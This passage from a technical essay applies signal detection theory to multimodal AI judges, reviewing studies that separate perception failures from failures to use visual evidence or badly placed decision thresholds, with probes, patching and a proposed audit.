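Repeated tests can help to identify a threshold that varies between trials. In *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015) showed people identical stimuli several times and collected confidence ratings. They used the ratings and the agreement between repetitions to estimate decision noise and encoding noise separately. An AI judge may give the same answer every time, so a better test would keep the image and the claim fixed and vary only the irrelevant text.

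The judge could also choose between two outputs with the same irrelevant text, so that any shift in the threshold cancels out. It would choose correctly 92% of the time if its true d' were 2, and 84% of the time if it were 1.41. But Park and colleagues' results show that a judge can also ignore the image when it compares two outputs, so this test doesn't isolate perception.

Even a direct question needs careful wording. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking on and off, on new drawings of 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer lines. When asked about the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 13% of the time, and the rate was at most 3% in the other three settings. When Watanabe stated the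 true answer and then asked how the picture looked, the models gave the illusion answer between 71% and 89% of the time.

The models may have learned how people describe these figures, or the drawings may affect them much as they affect people. Watanabe's data fit both explanations. A tester who asked only how the lines looked would conclude that the models had misread them, although the models could usually report the true lengths. A judge that has to decide whether a caption is true should therefore be asked what is in the image, not how it looks.

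## How can an evaluator's behaviour show that it saw the flaw and let it pass?

Testers can look for signs that an evaluator saw a flaw by asking it about the visual fact directly, removing the image, or editing the image so that the correct verdict changes. All three tests have exposed failures in multimodal judges, but each can also lead testers to misidentify the fault.

### Asking about the visual fact

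Park and colleagues questioned two judges about the image after the judges made errors. Each judge answered correctly after more than half of its errors, so those errors counted as failures of use.

Sometimes the judge's own explanation shows that it had the right information but didn't use it when scoring. In one of the paper's examples, a table lists eight Nobel Prize winners for Canada and one for Italy in the 1990s. The response gives the numbers as seven and three, and concludes that Canada had four more. Flex-Judge-VL-7B wrote out the correct numbers and the correct difference of seven, but then called the response accurate and gave it 5 out of 5, while the human score was 1.

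Another example is harder to classify. A response says that, according to a chart, Russia has 8.2 hospital beds per 1,000 people. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking listed 8.2 for Russia among the chart's values and approved the response. A judge that Park and colleagues had trained found no bar for Russia in the chart, and the human score was again 1 out of 5. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking apparently took the number from the response. It might well have answered correctly if asked a neutral question that didn't include the false number. The test would then record a failure of use, even though the model misread the chart while judging the response.

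A direct question such as "What colour is the tie?" also points the judge to the one detail that matters. When it evaluates a long caption, the judge has to decide for itself which of dozens of claims to check. A correct answer therefore shows that the judge could see the detail, but not that it did so before giving its verdict.

Some right answers are also lucky. If a judge that hasn't read the fact guesses correctly with probability g, then wrong answers reveal only a share 1 − g of the unread facts:

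unread facts = wrong answers / (1 − g)

The rest of the errors are failures of use. The table shows how much this correction matters for Park and colleagues' results.

| Chance of a lucky guess | Failures of use, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Failures of use, Flex-Judge-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| 1 in 4 | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 4.7% |

Guessing could account for most of the apparent failures of use if the questions were yes/no, but would matter little if they were open-ended. The paper does not give the format. The opposite error is also possible. A question about how many more winners Canada had than Italy requires subtraction as well as reading, so an arithmetic mistake would count as a failure of perception.

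A tester should also ask judges the same questions after correct verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a wrong answer after 46% of its errors. If it also did so after 46% of its correct verdicts, misreading would not explain why it erred on some pairs and not on others.

In their other comparison, which doesn't depend on questions, Park and colleagues added a reasoning error to the response that already misdescribed the image. The untrained judges then picked the correct response more than 80% of the time. When the only fault was visual, their accuracy was over 10% lower. So a judge can do well on a test of flawed responses by noticing bad reasoning, while making little use of the image.

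### Taking the image away

Zou and colleagues define a judge's image reliance score as its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. They tested six judges on two benchmarks of paired answers, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, where the right choice is the answer that people preferred. The scores ranged from −1.0 to 4.0 percentage points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right 65.5% of the time without the image and 66.5% with it.

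The researchers attribute this to a preference for informative answers, meaning answers that add explanations, facts or context to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, from the text alone. It agreed with human raters on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. The informativeness bias is then

accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when the better answer is less informative

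This bias is closely related to the threshold c. If we treat "the more informative answer is better" as the signal, the first accuracy is the hit rate H and the second is 1 − F. The bias therefore equals H + F − 1, which is zero exactly when c is zero. The table gives both measures for three judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge, using the formula for choices between two outputs. A negative c means the judge leans toward choosing the more informative answer.

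| | Accuracy, better answer more informative | Accuracy, better answer less informative | Informativeness bias | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 0.29 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 0.15 | −0.38 |

When the better answer was less informative, GPT-4o chose the worse one almost three-quarters of the time. But all three judges were also poor at telling better answers from worse ones. Phi-4-multimodal had the smallest informativeness bias but also the lowest d', which measures this ability, so a small bias doesn't show that a judge is good.

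A low image reliance score does not prove that a judge ignores the image, because using the image may barely improve its score on the benchmark. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs, so always choosing that answer would match their preferences slightly more often than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the image. Zou and colleagues found that the image helped more when the better answer was the less informative one, which is when a judge most needs the image.

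The image can also change many verdicts without changing accuracy, if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change, but it can change by far less. In their tests on four datasets, GPT-4o changed between 35% and 95% of its verdicts when a blank image replaced the real one.

Zou and colleagues also argue that judges choose the more informative answer even when they can recognize its error. They support this with examples like the park bench, where the judge answered correctly when asked directly. One of their experiments suggests that such cases may be a minority. They had GPT-4o answer each question itself, then judge the two candidate answers using its own as a reference. On pairs where the better answer was less informative, its accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. Either GPT-4o's own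 answers often lacked the fact that exposed the error, or they included it and GPT-4o still didn't use it. Before running the tests, the researchers also corrected human preferences they considered mistaken, so the results depend partly on their view of which answers were better.

### Does the judge notice that the image is missing?

A judge that relies on the image should object when it gets none. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested this on 26 models with a benchmark of 1,804 samples. The models scored responses from 1 to 10, first with the correct image and then with a black one. If y is the first score and ŷ the second, the measure, called Bias-Deviation, is

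average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

over all samples where y is above 1. A fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5, because the score has lost half of the eight points it could lose. A judge that ignores the image should get about 0, and one that always drops to the lowest score gets 1. The researchers also tried an unrelated image, and a black image with the question removed.

| | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image, no question |
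|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average of all models | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 took off only a fifth of the available points for responses to a question and an image it couldn't see. Gemini 3 Pro almost always noticed the problem. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will make this kind of check.

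Very low Bias-Deviation values may reflect only random variation, because the measure counts only falls in score. Suppose a judge gives every response an 8 the first time and a 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability the second time. Its Bias-Deviation would be 0.048 even if it never used the image, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini's 0.049 for black images.

Forcing a score is also artificial, since a judge should sensibly decline to score when the image is missing. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with an option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of samples and LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model trained to judge, on 6.5%. With those samples excluded, the average for the three kinds of missing input fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.31 to 0.18 for LLaVA-Critic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the lack of an abstention option did not cause their main results. But many of the excluded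 abstentions were proper responses, so the lower averages probably understate how often the judges noticed the problem.

Noticing that an image is black is a different ability from reading a real one. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57% when it came from another item. For four open models, the figures were 24% and 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest gap, at 90% and 33%, which suggests that it reacted more to a missing image than to wrong content. In MM-JudgeBias, the same model reacted more to unrelated images than to black ones, with values of 0.91 and 0.56 when thinking was on. The replacement images may explain why the two results differ, since Khanbayov and Kurban's could be quite similar to the originals, such as one bar chart for another.

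### Editing the image so that the verdict should change

In their main test, Khanbayov and Kurban start with a chain of reasoning about an image and insert one false visual claim, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. They then leave the text alone and change only that detail in the image, so that the claim becomes true. A judge that relies on the image should reject the text with the original image and accept it with the edited one.

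Their Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding

Re-encoding saves the image again without changing its content, so the second term subtracts verdict changes that the content didn't cause. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. A judge that always gives the wrong verdict also scores 1, because the score measures use of the image, not correctness.

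A low VGS could mean that the judge ignores the image or that it looks but misses the edit. To tell these apart, the researchers also measure the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR). This is the share of items for which the judge scores the correct text above the corrupted one when both come with the unedited image. If the wording alone doesn't reveal which text is corrupted, a judge that can't see the image should score the correct one higher at most half the time.

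The two scores together give an estimate of how many edits the judge misses. Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant fact correctly, and π₂ the share of edited images in which it does. The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading agrees with the claim in the text.
- The correct and corrupted texts are equally convincing without the image.
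- When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to read the false value that the corrupted text gives.

The judge then prefers the correct text exactly when it reads the original image correctly, so GEDR = π₁. It always rejects the corrupted text with the original image, and accepts it with the edited image exactly when it reads the new fact correctly, so the share of verdicts that change is π₂. Writing N for the share that change after re-encoding, VGS is π₂ − N, and

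π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − N

For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on charts, GEDR was 0.65, VGS was 0.21 and N was 0.03. These values give π₁ = 0.65, π₂ = 0.24 and an estimated miss rate of 0.41. The judge acted on edits 37% as often as it read the original fact.

### How many edits got through

The researchers tested nine judges on four datasets and based their main results on the 18 judge-dataset combinations from the two larger datasets, ChartQA (100 items) and HallusionBench (104 items). VGS was lower than GEDR in all 18. The median miss rate was 0.31, and the median π₂/π₁ was 0.54, so the typical judge acted on about 54% of the edits to facts it could otherwise read.

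That percentage is less reliable than it looks. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions, so every misreading produces the false value and the third assumption fails. On ChartQA alone, the published scores give a median of about 60%. The ratio also compares two totals without matching the items. If a judge reads 60 original images and 30 edited ones correctly, but only 20 items are in both groups, it has missed 40 edits to facts it could read, while subtracting the totals gives 30.

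A more serious problem is that GEDR counts any difference between the scores of two texts, while VGS counts only changes that cross the line between accepting and rejecting. A judge with a d' of 1 and a c of 0.8 flags 38% of flawed texts and 10% of sound ones, and it ranks a sound text above a flawed one 76% of the time. If it reads edited images as well as originals, re-encoding never changes its verdict, and its errors on the two images are independent, its verdict will change after 40% of edits. The formula would then give a miss rate of 0.36 and a ratio of 0.53, although its reading is no worse after the edit. A lenient threshold can therefore produce the same shortfall as the median judge's.

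### When a low score is a false alarm

In six of the 36 combinations, VGS was below 0.20 but GEDR was above one half. Khanbayov and Kurban count these as false alarms because of the high GEDR, though an auditor might take the low VGS as proof that the judge ignores the image.

| | Items | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
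| InternVL3-8B, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B, MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

Given the number of items, only the first two rates are clearly above one half. A judge that ignored the image could reach the other four by chance. Some of those four may still be real false alarms, because a judge that often gives both texts the same score would fall below one half without the image.

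Llama-3.2-Vision's result on ScienceQA is the most extreme. Each item shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted, and the task is to name that state's capital. The judge scored the correct text above the corrupted one all 22 times, but none of its verdicts changed when the researchers highlighted a different state. Taken literally, the formula implies that the judge read every original map and no edited map, which is hard to believe.

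The judge's raw scores offer a better explanation. After the edit, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting. The paper doesn't specify which text these averages describe, though a fall makes sense for the correct text, which the edit makes false. The researchers also asked this judge to report the highlighted state directly, and its answers differed from the estimate based on verdicts by 0.86. The judge evidently noticed the edits, but the threshold used to convert scores into verdicts hid its reaction, so the first assumption failed.

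### What the edits could not establish

If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, larger changes should alter their verdicts more often. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by altering bar heights in charts by different amounts. For three of four judges, larger changes did not produce more changed verdicts. The fourth showed a statistically significant rise, but its curve was almost flat. They report this as a null result, which leaves the cause of the missed edits open. Even a correct estimate of π₂ would not show whether a judge failed to perceive the edit. The "reading" in their model is the value the verdict uses, so a judge that perceives the edit but gives the text more weight also counts as missing it.

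Neither score predicted how well judges selected answers. When picking the best of several candidate texts for ChartQA, the eight judges tested chose a visually wrong one between 11% and 71% of the time. Judges with a higher GEDR tended to do worse on ChartQA and better on ScienceQA, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

The texts can also reveal the flaw without the image. In the first version of the ScienceQA test, the text named the highlighted state, so a judge could catch a wrong capital from general knowledge. With the name removed, judges could still rule out the false capital because it was usually not among the question's multiple-choice options. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 items to 22, and the open judges' detection rate without the image still ranged from 0.36 to 0.64. On MathVista, three of four judges scored correct texts about 7 to 9 out of 10 when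 the text concluded "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when it concluded "no". Such a yes-bias can distort both VGS and GEDR.

The researchers recoloured objects in ordinary photographs from GQA, but after seven rounds of improvements, human reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits. The researchers had set a minimum of 95%, so they dropped the dataset. In more than half of the failures, the new colour was not noticeable. The published results therefore cover mainly charts, diagrams and similar images, with errors that the researchers planted.

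One prediction did hold up on new data. Before testing Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers wrote down that its VGS would not exceed its GEDR on any dataset, and it was lower on all four. On ChartQA, though, VGS was only 0.04 and GEDR only 0.21, so the result there doesn't show that the judge used the charts at all.

### One audit for a judge

A tester can run all of these tests on the set of paired captions and photographs described earlier, in which a man's tie is blue in one photograph and red in the other. The judge scores both captions with both photographs, and a cut-off turns the scores into verdicts. These four scores already provide several measurements:

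- The verdicts on false and true captions give the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d' and c.
- The scores for the two captions with the same photograph give GEDR.
- The verdicts on the same caption with the two photographs give VGS, once the tester has added re-encoded copies.

The tester then gives the judge each caption without a photograph, to see what it can infer from the text, and asks it what colour the tie is in each photograph. The tester should ask about the tie in a separate conversation, because asking before the verdict would draw the judge's attention to it. The questions should also be open-ended, to keep lucky guesses rare.

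The answers and scores help sort the false captions that the judge passed.

| Answer about the tie | Scores for the two captions | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Perception |
| Right | False caption scored lower | Threshold |
| Right | False caption scored the same or higher | Use |

Suppose a judge sees 200 false and 200 true captions, drawn from 100 pairs of photographs. It flags 120 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones, so d' is 1.53 and c is 0.51. Of the 80 false captions it passes, it answers the colour question wrongly for 24 and correctly for 56. For 36 of those 56, it also gives the false caption the lower score. A neutral threshold should raise the hits to about 156 and the false alarms to about 44. The predicted gain of 36 hits matches the 36 misses that look like threshold errors. If the two numbers were far apart, the tester should check the shape of the ROC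 curve and look for noise in the scores before trusting either.

The sorting works better for groups than for single captions. A judge may score a false caption lower by chance or because red ties are less common, so the tester should compare the results with the runs without photographs. Sorting the captions that the judge flagged also helps. If the judge gives as many wrong answers about those as about the ones it missed, misreading is a poor explanation for its misses.

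Some apparent failures of use may arise because the judge never checked the tie's colour. The tester can identify these by asking about the colour and then requesting the verdict again in the same conversation. If the judge now flags the false caption, it can use the fact once it has retrieved it. If it answers that the tie is blue and still approves "a red tie", it has clearly failed to use the fact.

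The same design could also settle a question that JUPE left open, whether explanations change what judges perceive or only how they decide. The tester would attach a persuasive explanation to each caption and ask about the tie while the explanation was visible. If c rose while the answers stayed correct, the explanation would be affecting the judgment. If the judge began to call the blue tie red, the explanation would have changed at least what the judge reports seeing.

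## What do internal states show about where visual evidence is lost?

Asking a judge model directly about a tie's colour may make it process a detail that it skipped while judging. Researchers with access to the model's internal states (the lists of numbers it computes between receiving an image and writing an answer) can look for the colour there without asking.

In a typical vision-language model, an image passes through three parts:

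1. The vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each.
2. The connector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the converted patches together with the words of the prompt, layer by layer. At the last position, it gives every possible next word a score.

The tie's colour can be lost at any stage. The encoder may not encode it. The language model may fail to carry it from the image positions to the last position, where the answer forms. Or the colour may reach that position but be overridden by something else, such as an expectation that ties are red.

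### Probes and patches

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on internal states. To look for colour, a researcher records the state h at one layer for many images of known colour, then fits weights W and offsets b so that the largest entry of

Wh + b

belongs to the right colour. The model itself stays unchanged. If the probe also works on new images, the states at that layer contain information about colour that a weighted sum can extract.

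Probing reveals correlations, but activation patching can test whether a model's internal states affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two images and replaces the states at one layer in one run with those from the other. If the answer changes to match the image the inserted states came from, it depends on something in those states.

### Blue bananas

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that leading models often failed at tasks as simple as telling whether two circles overlap, which suggested that they perceive poorly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue that models often encode what they fail to report. They tested ten open models on 493 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. A model that calls the banana yellow may have missed the blue, or it may have encoded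 the blue but answered from its general knowledge of bananas.

Probes for the altered attribute already had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network in all seven of the smaller models. The probes were about equally confident on successes and failures. If the models had missed the blue when they erred, their states should have contained less information about colour in those cases. The researchers also measured encoding strength, the distance between a model's states for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. Encoding strength did not differ detectably between successes and failures in six of the ten models, and it was larger for failures in three of the other four.

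Successes and failures differed at the final layer, in the margin between the scores for "blue" and "yellow". Across the seven smaller models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the average margin and 0.198 with encoding strength.

For the patching test, the researchers took states from the model's run on the yellow banana and inserted them into its run on the blue one. Replacing the states at every position of one layer changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the states at the text positions changed at most 2%, and replacing only the state at the last position changed at most 1%. At that layer, the answer therefore depends on information spread over the image positions.

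### Doubts about the banana results

The correlation of 0.847 is close to circular. A picture counted as a success if "blue" outscored "yellow" at the final layer, so a model with a larger average margin will almost inevitably have more successes. The correlation of 0.198 comes from only seven models, and its 95% interval is roughly −0.65 to 0.83. The comparisons within each model are better evidence than either correlation.

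Those comparisons also have a problem, because they could count a picture as a failure even when the model answered correctly. For InternVL2-8B, the scores favored "yellow" or its equivalent on 212 of the 493 pictures (43%), but in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, 83.6% of the model's written answers were correct before any intervention. The gap is smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B, with 28% failures by the scores and 11.6% wrong answers. Many supposed failures were therefore probably correct answers, and including them would make encoding look similar in the two groups whatever caused the real errors.

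The patches only turned right answers into wrong ones. Replacing all the states for a blue banana with those for a yellow one is much like showing the model a yellow banana, so the changed answers don't explain why a model would call a blue banana yellow.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to repair errors by steering the models' internal states. They averaged the states for 200 recoloured pictures, subtracted the average for the ordinary versions, and added a multiple of this difference at every position while the model answered. They also tried a more selective method, which adjusted 100 learned features of the states. At the best layer for each of three models, accuracy on the other 293 pictures rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The better method for each model removed a net 15 to 29% of its errors.

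These small gains may not come from better use of the image. The accuracies are for recoloured pictures, so steering that always pushed the model towards unusual colours would raise them even if it also made the model call yellow bananas blue. In signal detection terms, the test measures hits but not false alarms, so a shift in threshold would look like an improvement. Steering worked best in early layers. For InternVL2-8B, it raised accuracy by 3.8 points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 at the layer where the visible colour overtakes the usual one. The researchers suggest that steering has to act before the decision forms, but weak early encoding could also explain the result.

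Models also sometimes favour the image over general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from the same dataset but asked what colour the object usually is. Five models were right 92 to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 18 to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often reported the colour in the picture.

The researchers then disabled a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. On pictures where a model had answered both kinds of question correctly, this switched 68 to 96% of the answers about usual colours to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about visible colours. Patching had already shown that these heads could restore an answer, and this test showed that the models also needed them to answer questions about usual colours. These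 models default to the visible colour and rely on the heads to override it with general knowledge.

### Images that leave the answer unchanged

In some cases, the encoder itself seems to register less. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved:

sensitivity = Σ p(word | original) × ln[p(word | original) / p(word | blurred)]

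The sum is 0 if the blur changes nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, it was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of questions.

Zhang also trained probes on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. On 83 images with low sensitivity, the probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, though blurring changed the model's preferred next word on only 2 to 11% of them. Zhang concludes that the encoder captures the evidence but the language model fails to use it.

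The same probes were right 86 to 91% of the time on matched images with high sensitivity. Assuming no bias towards either answer, their d' was about 1.2 to 1.6 on the low-sensitivity images and 2.2 to 2.6 on the high-sensitivity ones. In all six models, the encoders thus represented the blur less clearly on the images where it barely affected the output. Part of the loss may therefore lie in perception, contrary to Zhang's conclusion.

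Zhang measures the gap between encoder and output by subtracting the share of changed words from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. This measure overstates the problem, because a probe with chance accuracy of 50% would still produce a gap of 0.39 to 0.48.

An unchanged answer may also be correct after the blur. About half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects, yet the software that chose which region to blur found a region for more than 97% of the questions. When the object was absent, it must usually have picked something else, and the correct answer was still no. Qwen3-VL-8B made no errors on the fifth of POPE questions with the highest sensitivity, but it was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth with the lowest. These results link weak encoding more firmly to weak influence on the answer than to errors.

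### Arrows in diagrams

Relations between objects seem harder to encode than simple attributes. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows, asked Qwen3-VL-8B about the diagrams, and trained probes on individual patches. In the vision encoder, probes for node colour, node shape and counts became more accurate in deeper layers, while probes for properties of arrows stayed near chance.

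| | Chance | Model's answers | Probes in the vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrows | 20% | 83.8% | Above chance |
| Colour of an arrow | 12.5% | 80.6% | Near chance |
| Whether an arrow exists | 50% | 81.2% | Near chance |
| Direction of an arrow | 50% | 53.9% | Near chance |
| Whether a path exists | 50% | 55.9% | Near chance |

The model named arrow colours well, although the probes could hardly decode them from the encoder. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that information is missing. Each probe used one patch at a time, but identifying the colour of the arrow from A to B requires the patches that show the arrow and both labels. The connector passed the signals on almost unchanged. For most properties, probe accuracy then rose sharply at the words in the question that name the nodes, so the language model seems to gather the relevant information there.

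Yoshida and colleagues conclude that even the directions of arrows are present but unused, since some probes exceeded chance. But the score comes from the best of many positions, so it can exceed chance by luck. With 200 diagrams, the accuracy of a probe that guesses between two directions has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 100 independent guessers would average about 59%. The weak results for arrows could therefore reflect a failure to encode direction, a failure to use it, or both.

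The evidence that the model leaves visual signals unused is somewhat stronger for flowcharts, where probes in the vision encoder exceeded chance for every property. The model still scored exactly 50.0% on both directions and paths, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. An extreme bias towards one answer can hide any remaining ability to tell the cases apart, but comparing the scores the model assigns to each possible answer would reveal it.

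### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can be accurate without relying on the image. With thousands of numbers per state and few examples, it can learn accidental patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks for this problem, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and count only the accuracy above that baseline. A probe can also get its answer from the wording of the question, since some objects are usually above others. Removing or replacing the image, called image ablation, helps detect this.

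In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show why both checks matter. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. For questions about above and below, a probe reached 94% accuracy, compared with 63% when the labels were shuffled. The model answered only 59% of these questions correctly, and steering raised this to 79%. The model seemed to encode the spatial relation without using it to answer.

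The researchers then replaced each image with a grey rectangle. The model was still right 60% of the time, and steering still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the real image. A photograph from a different question gave the same result. Steering had mainly strengthened a preference for "above" that did not depend on the image.

The grey rectangle lowered accuracy on left and right questions from 82% to 49%, so the model had been using the image. On front and back questions, it raised accuracy from 31% to 45%, because the model had been using the image but tended to draw the opposite conclusion from it. This error lowers discrimination, and changing the threshold would not correct it.

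Removing only part of the evidence is a weaker test. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models fell to near chance without an image but lost much less accuracy with a blurred or partly masked one. The altered image may still contain enough information to answer.

A probe can also detect visual information that has no effect on the model's answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked models to match a marked shape in one image to its exact copy among four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe of its internal state at the answer position was correct 64% of the time. The probe was still 21 points ahead after Zhang recalibrated the model's scores for the four answer letters on separate data, to correct for any preference for certain letters. But deleting the signal that the probe used, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's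 accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

When the task was to match corresponding parts of different objects, the same model lost the information earlier. Reading the states at the relevant image positions was 16 points more accurate than probing the answer position, although the researcher made the first method's task easier by supplying the locations to compare. A single model can therefore lose evidence at different points on different tasks.

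### Attributing single errors

An average over many images doesn't show a developer what went wrong in a particular case. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the cause of individual failures from a model's internal states before it answers. Their questions require a model to recognize something and recall a fact about it, such as the country where a pictured palace stands.

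The researchers first used behavioural tests to label each error. A model counted as recognizing the palace if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. When a model recognized the palace but answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked again with the name included. A right answer meant that the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture, and a wrong answer meant that it had not stored the fact. They also degraded some images until recognition failed.

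Probes then predicted each of these outcomes. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged across four models. Random guessing would score about the proportion of cases that are positive.

| Distinction | Best probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unfamiliar object | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
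| Missing fact or failed recall | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the probe could have reached it by detecting the artificial damage. Probes predicted recognition moderately well, and did best with an internal state from the end of the image. They could barely distinguish a missing fact from failed recall, although the two problems need different remedies.

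Accuracy also rose by 31 to 39 points when the predictions were used to choose a remedy for each question. This gain is a poor measure of how well the predictions attributed errors, because GPT-5 carried out the remedies and often supplied the missing fact. Another limitation is that "knowing" here means knowing facts about a recognized object. A judge that can see a blue tie and still approves "a red tie" doesn't lack such a fact, so the labels would need to change before they could separate a judge's failures to perceive from its failures to use what it perceives.

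### From answers to verdicts

All these studies examine models that answer questions. A judge also has to compare the image with someone else's claim, and it outputs a verdict instead of a colour or a direction. Laubrock's experiments on German texts, described earlier, compared internal states with verdicts but involved no images.

Findings about the early stages carry over best. In many vision-language models, the encoder processes only the image, and each position in the language model can draw only on earlier positions. If the image comes first in the prompt, the states at the image positions are then the same whatever text follows. A probe that finds a blue tie there before a direct question will find it there before a caption too. In a judge of this kind, a persuasive explanation placed after the image can't alter those states. It can only affect what later positions take from them.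 (This does not hold if the text comes first or if the model lets image positions draw on the whole prompt.)

The later stages are less likely to carry over to judges. Lietzow and colleagues got very different behaviour on the same pictures by changing the question, and asking for a verdict changes it more. A judge's final margin is also between "flag" and "pass", so it depends on the judge's threshold as well as on the tie.

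The paired photographs and captions from the behavioural audit would allow a direct test of where visual evidence is lost, because a probe can't infer the tie's real colour from the caption's wording. The researcher would train one probe to detect the tie's colour at the image positions and another to detect it where the verdict forms, then apply both to new photographs with false captions that the judge accepted.

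| Colour at the image positions | Colour where the verdict forms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not readable | Not readable | Perception, unless the probe is too simple |
| Readable | Not readable | The evidence was lost inside the language model |
| Readable | Readable | Use or threshold |

In the last case, comparing the margin between "flag" and "pass" for the two captions helps distinguish a failure to use the visual evidence from a poorly placed decision threshold, just as comparing the captions' scores did in the audit.

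Patching can then test whether the verdict depends on the tie. The researcher would replace only the states for the patches that show the blue tie with those from the photograph of the red one. A judge that had flagged "a red tie" should now pass it. If the judge had already passed the false caption, its verdict may not change even if it depends on the tie, so the researcher should check whether the margin moves.

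## What can be fixed by moving the threshold?

A developer can make a judge flag more or fewer outputs without improving how it reads images, often with just a new cut-off or one more sentence in the prompt. Moving the threshold helps only if the current one is wrong for the judge's task, and a value of c far from 0 does not establish that.

### Where the threshold should sit

The best threshold minimizes the total cost of misses and false alarms. At that point, flagging an output and passing it have the same expected cost. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the output were flawed than if it were sound. The judge should flag an output when

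likelihood ratio > sound outputs per flawed output × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the humps are bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the midpoint is e^(c × d'). Taking logarithms gives the formula for the best c from the first section, which Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, also derive:

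best c = ln(right-hand side) / d'

Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed, and each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of 10. The right-hand side is then 19 × 1/10 = 1.9, and its logarithm is 0.64. The table applies this to a fairly good judge and to one with a d' of 0.54, the average in JUPE without explanations.

| | d' | c | Hits | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
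| Better judge, best threshold | 1.5 | 0.43 | 63% | 12% | 300 |
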